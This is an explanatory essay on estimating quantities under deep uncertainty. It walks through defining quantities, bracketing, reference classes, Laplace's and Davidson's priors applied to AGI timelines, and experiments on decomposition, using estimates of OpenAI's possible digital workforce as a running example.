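# Estimating Under Deep Uncertainty: Turning Vague Judgments of Scale into Numbers That Can Be Updated

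## What the exercise is and the ideas it needs

Estimation under deep uncertainty is the practice of putting numbers on a quantity when data are thin and experts disagree about what determines it. Astronomers do it when they estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy could send a radio signal, and climate scientists do it when they estimate how much doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The estimator names the inputs the answer depends on, gives each a range, combines the ranges, and revises them when new evidence arrives. The numbers are still judgments, but other people can see how the estimator reached them.

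Two people can agree that AI companies could soon run an enormous digital workforce while one imagines a hundred thousand workers and the other a billion. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is more vivid but no easier to check. Starting from that phrase, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, multiplied the number of AI chips that projected memory shipments would allow through 2027 by the number of AI agents one chip can run at once. For the most capable models, they estimated that the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

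Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, had asked a similar question about a single company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, roughly 10 to 100 trillion, by the number that equals one human workday, roughly 0.24 to 8 million. A token is a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. Both numbers are parameters, meaning named inputs to an estimate, each with a unit and a date, whose values people can argue over and replace.

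Once the claim has this form, a critic can dispute one input and leave the rest alone. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests watching whether future systems stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per workday. A reader who finds ten million more believable than one million can substitute it, keep the same figure for total tokens per day, and get an estimated workforce one tenth the size.

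New data can also update one part of the estimate without changing the others. Denain and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, later put the company's total for 2025 at about 1.7 million, with roughly half of it running models. That finding raises the figure for tokens per day but leaves the one for the workday unchanged. However, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so an estimator who had updated only the computing power would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

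### Deep uncertainty

The term comes from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-range planning for the research institute RAND, used it for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another;
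- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The definition joins the items with "and/or", so trouble with any one of them is enough to count as deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives almost the same definition today.

People disagree about the models, probabilities and values involved in estimating the digital workforce. Some analysts skip tokens and divide a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. By that method OpenAI could run about 100,000 workers, while Denain and colleagues, who count tokens, arrived at a median of 7 million. People who accept the token model still disagree about its inputs. A workday comes to 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, and as many as 8 million based on what GPT-5 used on software tasks. An employer and a translator looking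 for work will also value the same 7 million workers quite differently. An estimate of scale can help with the models and the probabilities, but its users have to judge the value themselves.

A dice game has none of this. Two fair dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways, six of which make seven, so the probability of a seven is one in six, and everyone agrees on how to calculate it. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the same distinction using roulette. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) quote the passage in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty. Keynes says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, but that the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are, and he writes of such matters that "we simply do not know."

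*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) calls the randomness of the dice aleatory uncertainty. More throws may improve one's estimate of the odds, but the next throw stays just as random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and research can reduce it. Uncertainty about the number of tokens in a workday is mostly epistemic, since someone could run more tasks and count. The paper treats ignorance as separate from both. In that case the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unrecognised, and neither a distribution nor a plausible range means much. This limits the whole exercise, because nobody can give a range to a parameter that nobody has thought of.

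Ordinary forecasting is closer to predicting dice rolls. An insurer pricing car accidents has a long record of similar cases and an agreed way of counting them, and the year's claims soon show whether the price was right. Lempert and colleagues accept that weighting outcomes by their probabilities makes sense for many short-term policy problems of this kind, but they reject it for the far future. They argue that a radical invention or a political revolution could matter more than everything else, and that there is no way of knowing how likely such events are. Asking experts does not solve this, because experts consistently underestimate their chance of being surprised. Lempert and colleagues also object on political grounds that when many parties must decide together, each will pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

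Lempert and colleagues argued for this view but did not score old long-range probabilities against what later happened. Lempert still holds it, and in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) he warns that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He and his colleagues developed an alternative, robust decision making, which is a way to find actions that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

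This is a strong argument against putting a single best guess on a vague claim and then treating it as settled. It is a weaker argument against giving a range and expecting to revise it, although a range on paper can look more like a measurement than it is. In a footnote on climate policy, Lempert and colleagues concede that evidence might bring scientists to agree on a distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming that a given rise in greenhouse gases produces. They see no prospect of similar agreement on the probability that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. So a single problem can have some parameters that rest on evidence and others that rest on little more than opinion, and naming the parameters lets a reader tell which is which.

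### The probability terms

In this kind of work, a probability is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A distribution spreads that confidence over the possible values of a quantity. For a fair die, it assigns one-sixth to each face.

Suppose an estimator thinks a workforce is equally likely to number 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 million. The median, the value with as much probability above it as below it, is 10 million. The mean, the average weighted by probability, is (1 + 3 + 10 + 30 + 100) / 5 = 28.8 million. The possibility of 100 million raises the mean but not the median. Quantities of unknown scale often have long upper tails like this, so someone who gives a "central estimate" without saying whether it is the mean or the median can mislead by a factor of three.

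A 90% range has a low end and a high end, and the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between them. A commuter who gives 25 to 60 minutes as the 90% range for the trip to work should expect the trip to fall outside that range about one day in ten. The remaining 10% is usually split evenly, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

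An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 300 and 30,000 are two orders of magnitude apart. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the same number always covers the same distance, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The midpoint between 10 and 1,000 is 100, rather than 505 as on an ordinary scale. Logarithmic scales suit quantities that people know only to within some factor. If someone thinks a figure "could be ten times higher or ten times lower", their range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but very lopsided on an ordinary one.

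Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. A die shows a six one time in six, but given that the number is even, the chance is one in three. Bayes' rule uses conditional probabilities to work out how far a piece of evidence E should move one's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an estimator gives 20% to the hypothesis that a company will double its chips within a year, then hears of a large order for power equipment. The estimator thinks such an order is 60% likely if the company is about to double its chips and 20% likely if it is not. The overall probability of the order is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the new confidence is (0.6 × 0.2) / 0.28, or about 43%. How far the estimate moves from 20% depends on the ratio of 60 to 20. If the order had been equally likely either way, the estimate should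 have stayed at 20%, however striking the news.

### Calibration, and why it is hard to get here

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A well-calibrated estimator's 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten. The common failure is overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow for what one knows.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A person who answers every question about the size of a workforce with "between one and a trillion" will nearly always be right, but the answer is uninformative. Similarly, a weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good range must also be narrow enough to rule out answers that somebody might otherwise have believed. Narrowing a range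 makes it less likely to contain the truth, so the skill lies in giving the narrowest range that still contains the truth as often as promised.

How narrow a range needs to be depends on the question. Denain and colleagues' median estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million, nearly three orders of magnitude. That range is far too wide to settle whether the workforce would exceed the 2.1 million people employed by the world's largest employer. But it is informative to someone who thought the company could run several billion digital workers, or only a few thousand.

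The main difficulty of the exercise is that people learn calibration from answers, and here the answers come late or never. Someone who makes ranges for next month's inflation or next week's football scores soon finds out how many missed and can widen the next ones. Even then, learning takes many questions. An estimator whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right and looking well calibrated on a short test.

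Questions about the distant future give no such practice. Lempert and colleagues describe how, for the Chicago world's fair of 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 noted commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One predicted that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another that three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the 74 predicted fairly well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones, and the answers came too late for any of them to learn from.

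Some estimates can never be checked against a known answer. No statistical office counts digital workers, and their number depends partly on how many tokens the estimator chooses to treat as equivalent to an hour of human thought. An estimator who is well calibrated on questions that resolve quickly may keep some of that calibration on slower ones, but results on the quick questions can't show how much. Splitting the estimate into parameters helps a little, because some of them can be checked sooner than the whole. A company may publish its daily token count long before anyone agrees on what a digital worker is, and the estimator can then check the range for that parameter.

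The estimator first defines the quantity, with a unit and a date, and looks for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting value. They then split the quantity into parameters, a step called decomposition, and set a 90% range for each, consulting several experts where possible. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these ranges into one by drawing every parameter at random from its distribution many times and recording the results. If the outcome requires several events in sequence, the estimator links them with conditional probabilities. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to find which ones affect the answer, which shows where better evidence would help most. The estimator then rounds the result to the precision the evidence supports, updates it when new evidence arrives, and scores old ranges once the true values are known.

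## Defining the quantity and finding a starting value

An estimate needs a question with a numerical answer. Many claims about scale don't address such a question because they rely on words such as "enormous" or "quite unlikely", which people take to mean very different amounts.

### What people hear in probability words

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the judgment, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80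 to 20.

Analysts and policy officials also disagreed about "serious possibility" when a CIA survey asked them to put odds on such expressions. Only 49% of the analysts and 55% of the officials came within ten percentage points of their own group's most common answer, compared with 78% and 87% for "better than even chance".

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since put similar questions to far more people, using an online quiz described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. More than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, found that the middle 80% of answers ran from 60% to 85% for "likely" and from 5% to 30% for "unlikely". "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, from 25% to 80%, although British officials define it as 40% to 50%. Most of the volunteers were native English speakers, so the spread among all readers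 may well be wider.

Publishing a table of definitions helps less than one might expect. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had meant. A quarter of them read "very likely" as less than 70%. Among people who saw the words without numbers beside them, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, even though half of this group could open the panel's table at any time. Readers mostly erred towards 50%. The wider public seems to err further. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports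 that the mean readings in Budescu's research were 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely".

Readers come closer to the official meaning of a probability word when the numbers appear in the same sentence. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, this cut the share of readings outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table or a pop-up note helped much less, and in an earlier survey by Budescu's team, readers had opened the table only one time in eight. The words may not be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment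 with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges worked better than words alone, whether or not words accompanied the ranges.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", opposed fixed definitions for words of probability because they thought these would give language a bogus precision. Budescu and colleagues accept that a vague word lets scientists who disagree endorse the same statement, but they suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the scientists' opinions do. A numerical range can allow for the scientists' disagreement without adding differences in how readers interpret a word. Kent's chart used such ranges, defining "probable" as 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. He assigned no odds to "possible", which he reserved for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to stop attaching adjectives such as "serious" to it.

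All of these experiments dealt with probabilities, which at least have to lie between 0 and 100%. "Enormous" has no upper limit.

### What a usable quantity needs

A number does not help if people disagree about what it measures. One sentence in Budescu and colleagues' experiment was about the chance that a major system of ocean currents would undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Two readers who agreed on the odds could still disagree about what counts as large. The researchers advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. They also found that readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about extreme hot and cold weather than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suspect this was because the weather claim was vague, though the two events also differ in other ways.

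A usable quantity answers five questions:

- What is the unit?
- What date or period does the number refer to?
- Which people, companies or machines does it cover?
- What observation would count as the answer, and who would make it?
- What does the forecast assume, for example that governments do not intervene?

Forecasters often leave their assumptions unstated, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one forecaster expects a company to run 20 million digital workers if no government restricts AI chips. Another agrees, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a restriction that would halve the number, so they report a mean of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 million. Their numbers differ, but they have the same view of the company. If a restriction comes, only the second forecast still applies, because the first assumed there would be none.

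Decision analysts apply a clarity test to the whole definition. They imagine a person who can see every future record but cannot ask what the author meant. The question is clear enough if that person could write down the answer. "Will AI have a big effect on employment by 2030?" fails because the person would have to ask what "big" means and whose employment matters.

The claim that "AI companies could soon run an enormous digital workforce" also fails. It takes several changes to repair it, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI supplies most of them:

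1. "AI companies" becomes OpenAI, and only the chips it uses for running models. Epoch AI put these at about 44% of the company's computing power, with the rest going to training and experiments.
2. "Soon" becomes October 2025, when Epoch AI made its estimate. A later date would do equally well, but it would need new inputs.
3. "Workforce" becomes a number of eight-hour human workdays, with a stated number of tokens to each.
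4. "Could run" becomes the number of tokens that the chips are able to generate in a day. The number that users actually request is a different quantity. Epoch AI estimated it separately, from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and then blended the two estimates.
5. The estimate covers only the tasks that AI models could do at that date. This is a condition, and without it the number looks like a forecast of lost jobs.
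6. "Enormous" drops out, and the number takes its place.

The new question is, "On tasks that its models could do in October 2025, how many human workdays' worth of tokens could OpenAI's chips for running models generate in a day?" Readers can then judge whether the answer is enormous.

Even this version does not quite pass the clarity test, because the answer depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, but used up to a million tokens on an hour of software work. A stricter question would name the kind of work, but its answer would not apply to other kinds.

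### Bracketing a quantity one knows nothing about

People who say they have "no idea" how large a quantity is can usually find a range for it by ruling out values that are clearly too low or too high. For example, most people would say they don't know how many people are on aeroplanes at this moment. But they can work out that the number is more than 1,000, because three or four large airliners carry that many, and less than a billion, because that would be one person in eight. They can then test 10,000 and 100 million in the same way, and keep narrowing the range until the answer is no longer obvious. Someone who begins to hesitate at 200,000 and at 20 million can use those values as the ends of a starting range.

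The same method can set bounds on the size of the digital workforce. One billion workers is a possible ceiling. At 240,000 tokens per workday, the lowest of the figures for human work, they would need 240 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed about 980 trillion in all of July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so OpenAI would have to generate more than seven times as many tokens as Google's models processed, which is hard to believe. The floor comes from assuming that each of ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages used only 100 tokens, a small fraction of the 4,000 that Epoch AI assumed. That makes 400 billion tokens a day, or 50,000 workers at 8 million tokens per workday.

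The answer therefore probably lies between 50,000 and one billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 7 million, the same as Epoch AI's median. The match is partly luck, since a ceiling of ten billion would have moved the midpoint to 22 million. It is also partly because both calculations use some of the same data.

Starting from the absurd values and moving inwards is better than starting from a best guess and moving outwards, because people who start from a guess tend to stay too close to it. Bracketing only draws out related facts that a person already knows, so someone who has never heard of tokens or ChatGPT would have no reason to find any of these numbers absurd.

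### Reference classes and trends

Past cases can often suggest a starting value between the outer limits of a bracket. To estimate how long a new data centre will take to build, one can list similar data centres, find how long each took, and start from the median. The planned centre may have features that justify a different figure, but the builders of the earlier centres presumably thought the same about theirs.

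This fails when the case is new, since there may be no similar cases, or several loosely similar sets that give different answers. If a digital workforce is a kind of employer, the reference class is companies, and the largest has 2.1 million employees. But the difficulty of hiring, paying and managing people limits the size of companies, not the number of copies of a program. If a digital workforce is instead a quantity of computing power, the natural comparison is with the human brain, which gives about 100,000 workers. Neither comparison is close enough to be strong evidence. Part of the problem may still have a usable reference class. For example, Google's token count is a single case, but it is a good check on an estimate of OpenAI's.

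Extrapolating a trend means estimating a quantity from its own history instead of from other cases. Epoch AI knew that ChatGPT had handled 2.63 billion messages a day in June 2025 and 451 million a day a year earlier, a growth factor of 5.8 a year. At that rate, volume would grow over the quarter from June to September by a factor of the fourth root of 5.8, or about 1.55. Multiplying 2.63 billion by 1.55 gives about 4 billion messages a day in September.

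That is reasonable for three months, but two years of growth at the same rate would bring the figure to 88 billion by June 2027, or more than ten messages a day for every person on Earth. People cannot keep increasing their messages at that pace, although software that sends messages for them might. Two data points can't show whether growth is already slowing, and even a long series won't show a limit that growth has not yet reached. A trend is most useful over a period shorter than the record it is based on, and that record is very short for a new quantity.

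### Events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, there is no trend to extend, and the record contains only a number of years without it. The simplest estimate divides the number of occurrences by the number of years, which gives zero. This is clearly wrong, because many things happen for the first time.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the problem by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, to the real ones. If an event has not occurred in n years, its chance of occurring next year under this rule is 1/(n + 2).

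Before any years have passed, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half that the event will happen in the first year, which is far too high for most things worth forecasting. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates that someone using the rule at the birth of AI research in 1956 would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of period. Counting attempts by month instead of by year raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

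Davidson's solution is to let the estimator choose the probability for the first year, p. Let N = 1/p, so that p = 1/300 means N = 300. The estimator then imagines one success and N − 1 failures in place of Laplace's one of each. After n real years of failure there is one success in N + n observations, and the chance for next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

The same result follows from probability theory. Suppose the event has a fixed but unknown chance x of happening each year, and the estimator's confidence in each value of x is proportional to (1 − x)^(N − 2). The average of x under this distribution is 1/N, the chosen first-year probability. By Bayes' rule, a year without the event multiplies the confidence in each x by 1 − x, the probability of such a year. After n such years, the confidence is proportional to (1 − x)^(N + n − 2). This is the original expression with N + n in place of N, so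 the average is now 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, where the estimator starts with equal confidence in every value of x.

If the starting estimate of the annual chance is p = 1/300 and n = 65 years have passed without the event, next year's chance is 1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or about 0.27%. The chance of no event in the next k years is (m − 1)/m × m/(m + 1) × … × (m + k − 2)/(m + k − 1), where m = 1/p + n. This simplifies to (m − 1)/(m + k − 1), so the chance of at least one event is k/(m + k − 1). Over ten years that is 10/374, or about 2.7%.

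Davidson uses rain to show how much the choice of p matters. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because a traveller who expected a dry country is not surprised by ten dry days.

The formula also assumes a certain readiness to revise the first estimate. Davidson's full version divides n by a number v, which is larger the more firmly the estimator holds that first estimate. Starting from 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower the estimate to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, arguing that nobody had reason to be very sure of p at the start.

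### The rule applied to AI timelines

Davidson wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what that person should have believed by 2021.

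Davidson looked for a value of p in four reference classes. The first was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and drew from them values as high as 1/50 and a conservative 1/300. In the lower figure, he tried to allow for the failed projects that the list leaves out. The second class was inventions that transformed work and society, which are so rare that p should be below about 1/130. The third, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data, with about one unsolved conjecture in 170 resolved each year, but Davidson thought it was the least similar to AGI. The fourth was every technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. It suggested a ceiling of about 1/100, because applying a higher p to all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.

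Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for p, with 1/300 as his central value, and described all the arguments as fairly weak. After 64 years of failure and with 16 years to go, a p of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in research effort instead of calendar years raised the chance to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%. Weighing the different versions together, he arrived at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

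That figure is now of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems had come to AGI, and acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence available. The abilities AI systems have gained since 2021 are evidence of this kind.

The main objection to the method is that the answer depends on p and on the year one starts counting from, and the estimator chooses both. Counting calendar years, Davidson's own results for the chance of AGI by 2036 vary as follows:

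| First-year probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The year 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650 is roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The start date matters a lot when p is high but hardly at all when p is low. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would lower the chance to about 0.2% for any p in the table. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less because they saw far less technological progress than modern ones. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern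 years, and the central estimate is about 3%.

He has no such reply for p. Under the central assumptions, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the starting value determines nearly all of the answer. Davidson acknowledges this, concluding that the failure to build AGI so far was weak evidence against its arriving soon, and that anyone who gave it a much lower chance than he did must have expected from the start that it would take centuries. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method, likewise treats the choice of reference classes as the method's most important part.

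A commenter on the LessWrong version of the guide went further and called the framework useless, because a "first trial" at building AGI is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that could have succeeded or failed, but p can also be read as a forecast of how long AGI would take. If p is 1/N, the formula implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. A p of 1/300 is therefore the opinion that, as of 1956, AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years. People can argue about that without imagining a first trial, and anyone who finds it too pessimistic can substitute another figure. Someone who would have said 50 years has a p of 1/51, which gives a 16/130 chance, or about 12%, by 2036.

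## Breaking the quantity into parameters

Decomposition means splitting a quantity into parts, estimating each one and combining the results. Few people could say how much petrol a country with 30 million cars burns in a year, but many could guess that a car travels about 12,000 kilometres a year and uses about 7 litres per 100 kilometres. That makes 840 litres per car, or about 25 billion litres in all. Splitting the question up lets people use facts they know but would not have used in a single guess.

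When an estimate is the product of several parts, the errors in those parts multiply too. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two parts that are each 20% too high. Their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Decomposition works only when the whole is hard to estimate directly, each part is easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts do not lean the same way.

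Independent errors partly cancel. If four parts are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about four, because on a logarithmic scale the combined error grows with the square root of the number of parts (2^√4 = 4). If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2^4 = 16. This can easily happen, since someone enthusiastic about a technology may set every part a little high.

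### Experiments on single numbers

Early evidence for splitting a quantity into parts was encouraging. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States grew in 1969. Half answered directly, and the others estimated parts, such as the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes each smoked a day. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts. The gains were largest on the questions that students found hardest. Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which the students already knew roughly.

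MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the benefit was limited to very large and unfamiliar numbers, which people find hard to judge. For example, Armstrong's 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards sent in to a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

To test the idea, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned people to estimate either the whole quantity or its parts. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so 1 means an exact estimate and 10 means an estimate ten times too high or too low.

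| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
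| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities, although the gain was statistically clear only for area, car accidents and wheat. The median error across the six problems fell from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8.5, roughly a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as roughly twentyfold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other.

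Decomposition made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, and the estimates of Argentine immigration show why. One of the parts was the US population, which the median person misjudged by a factor of two. People's answers varied as much for the parts as for the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the estimates built from parts ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, entirely above the true figure of 2,800. Decomposition did help for wheat, where people agreed more closely on the parts than on the whole.

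The two researchers also reanalysed the 1975 data and a 1988 study by MacGregor and others. Decomposition cut the median error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 for six large and uncertain quantities from the 1988 study, and from 18 to 5.7 for three such quantities from the 1975 data. For five ordinary quantities from the 1988 study, it raised the median error from 1.8 to 2.3. These results are weaker evidence than the new experiment's, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "large" and "uncertain" after the data existed, and five of the 16 problems from 1988 fell into neither group.

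### Ranges, groups and AI models

A better central estimate doesn't guarantee a better range. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people to give full probability distributions for almanac quantities. Some people assessed each quantity directly, some assessed parts that the experimenters chose, and some chose their own parts. Decomposition did not significantly improve the accuracy of the medians or the calibration of the distributions, and it made no difference who chose the parts.

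Breaking the quantity into parts changed the direction of the errors. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and many true values lay above their 99th percentile. People who worked from parts tended to guess too high, and many true values lay below their 1st percentile. An estimator who switches from a single guess to a product of parts should therefore check the low end of the range more carefully.

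MacGregor and Armstrong found that estimating a quantity in parts made people only slightly less overconfident. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. People who estimated parts expected 33%, and 9% were. The gap was smaller mainly because the extra work had made them less sure of themselves.

Groups may do better than individuals at this kind of reasoning, because other people can challenge each step. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in Argentina in which people discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms. One group estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires, which has 206. Its members compared the monument to a 20-storey building, argued over whether each floor would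 have 10 or 15 steps, and settled on 250.

In the first experiment, with 125 groups of four, groups that reasoned this way made smaller errors, but more careful groups might have been more likely to choose the method. To address this, the second experiment randomly assigned 60 groups either to split the problem or to share and combine their initial guesses. Groups that split the problem made smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). Their joint answer was better than 73% of the members' initial guesses, compared with 63% for groups that combined guesses.

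In the third experiment, 160 people were told to split the problem, half of them in groups and half alone. Both the groups and the individuals improved on their first guesses, but the groups improved more. People in groups also used more phrases such as "too much" and "better", which suggests that they were correcting one another's intermediate figures. No groups discussed the questions without splitting them, so it's unclear how much of the groups' advantage came from splitting the problem together and how much from discussion alone.

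AI models can also err by choosing bad factors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had small AI models list the factors in an estimation problem, then used a program to multiply them. The share of answers off by more than 100-fold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They note that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than a single wrong guess. They did not test the most capable models, which may choose better factors.

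### Multiplying yes/no probabilities

Most of this evidence concerns amounts. There is much less evidence that decomposition improves forecasts of an event's probability, where people list the steps that must all happen and multiply their chances. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, looked for tests of this practice and found almost none. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and others, which said that many proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith". According to the review, decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that the forecaster tires. The post also cites several writers who argue that multiplying a chain of steps reliably makes events look too unlikely.

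Older experiments gave mixed results. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *Consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, found that 36 forecasters were no better calibrated when the researchers combined their probabilities for the parts than when they judged compound events directly. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately and consistently when they worked through conditional probabilities. The paper's explanation is that combining several judgments averages out random errors and makes extreme answers less common. That could help with almost any question, whether or not the parts draw on useful knowledge.

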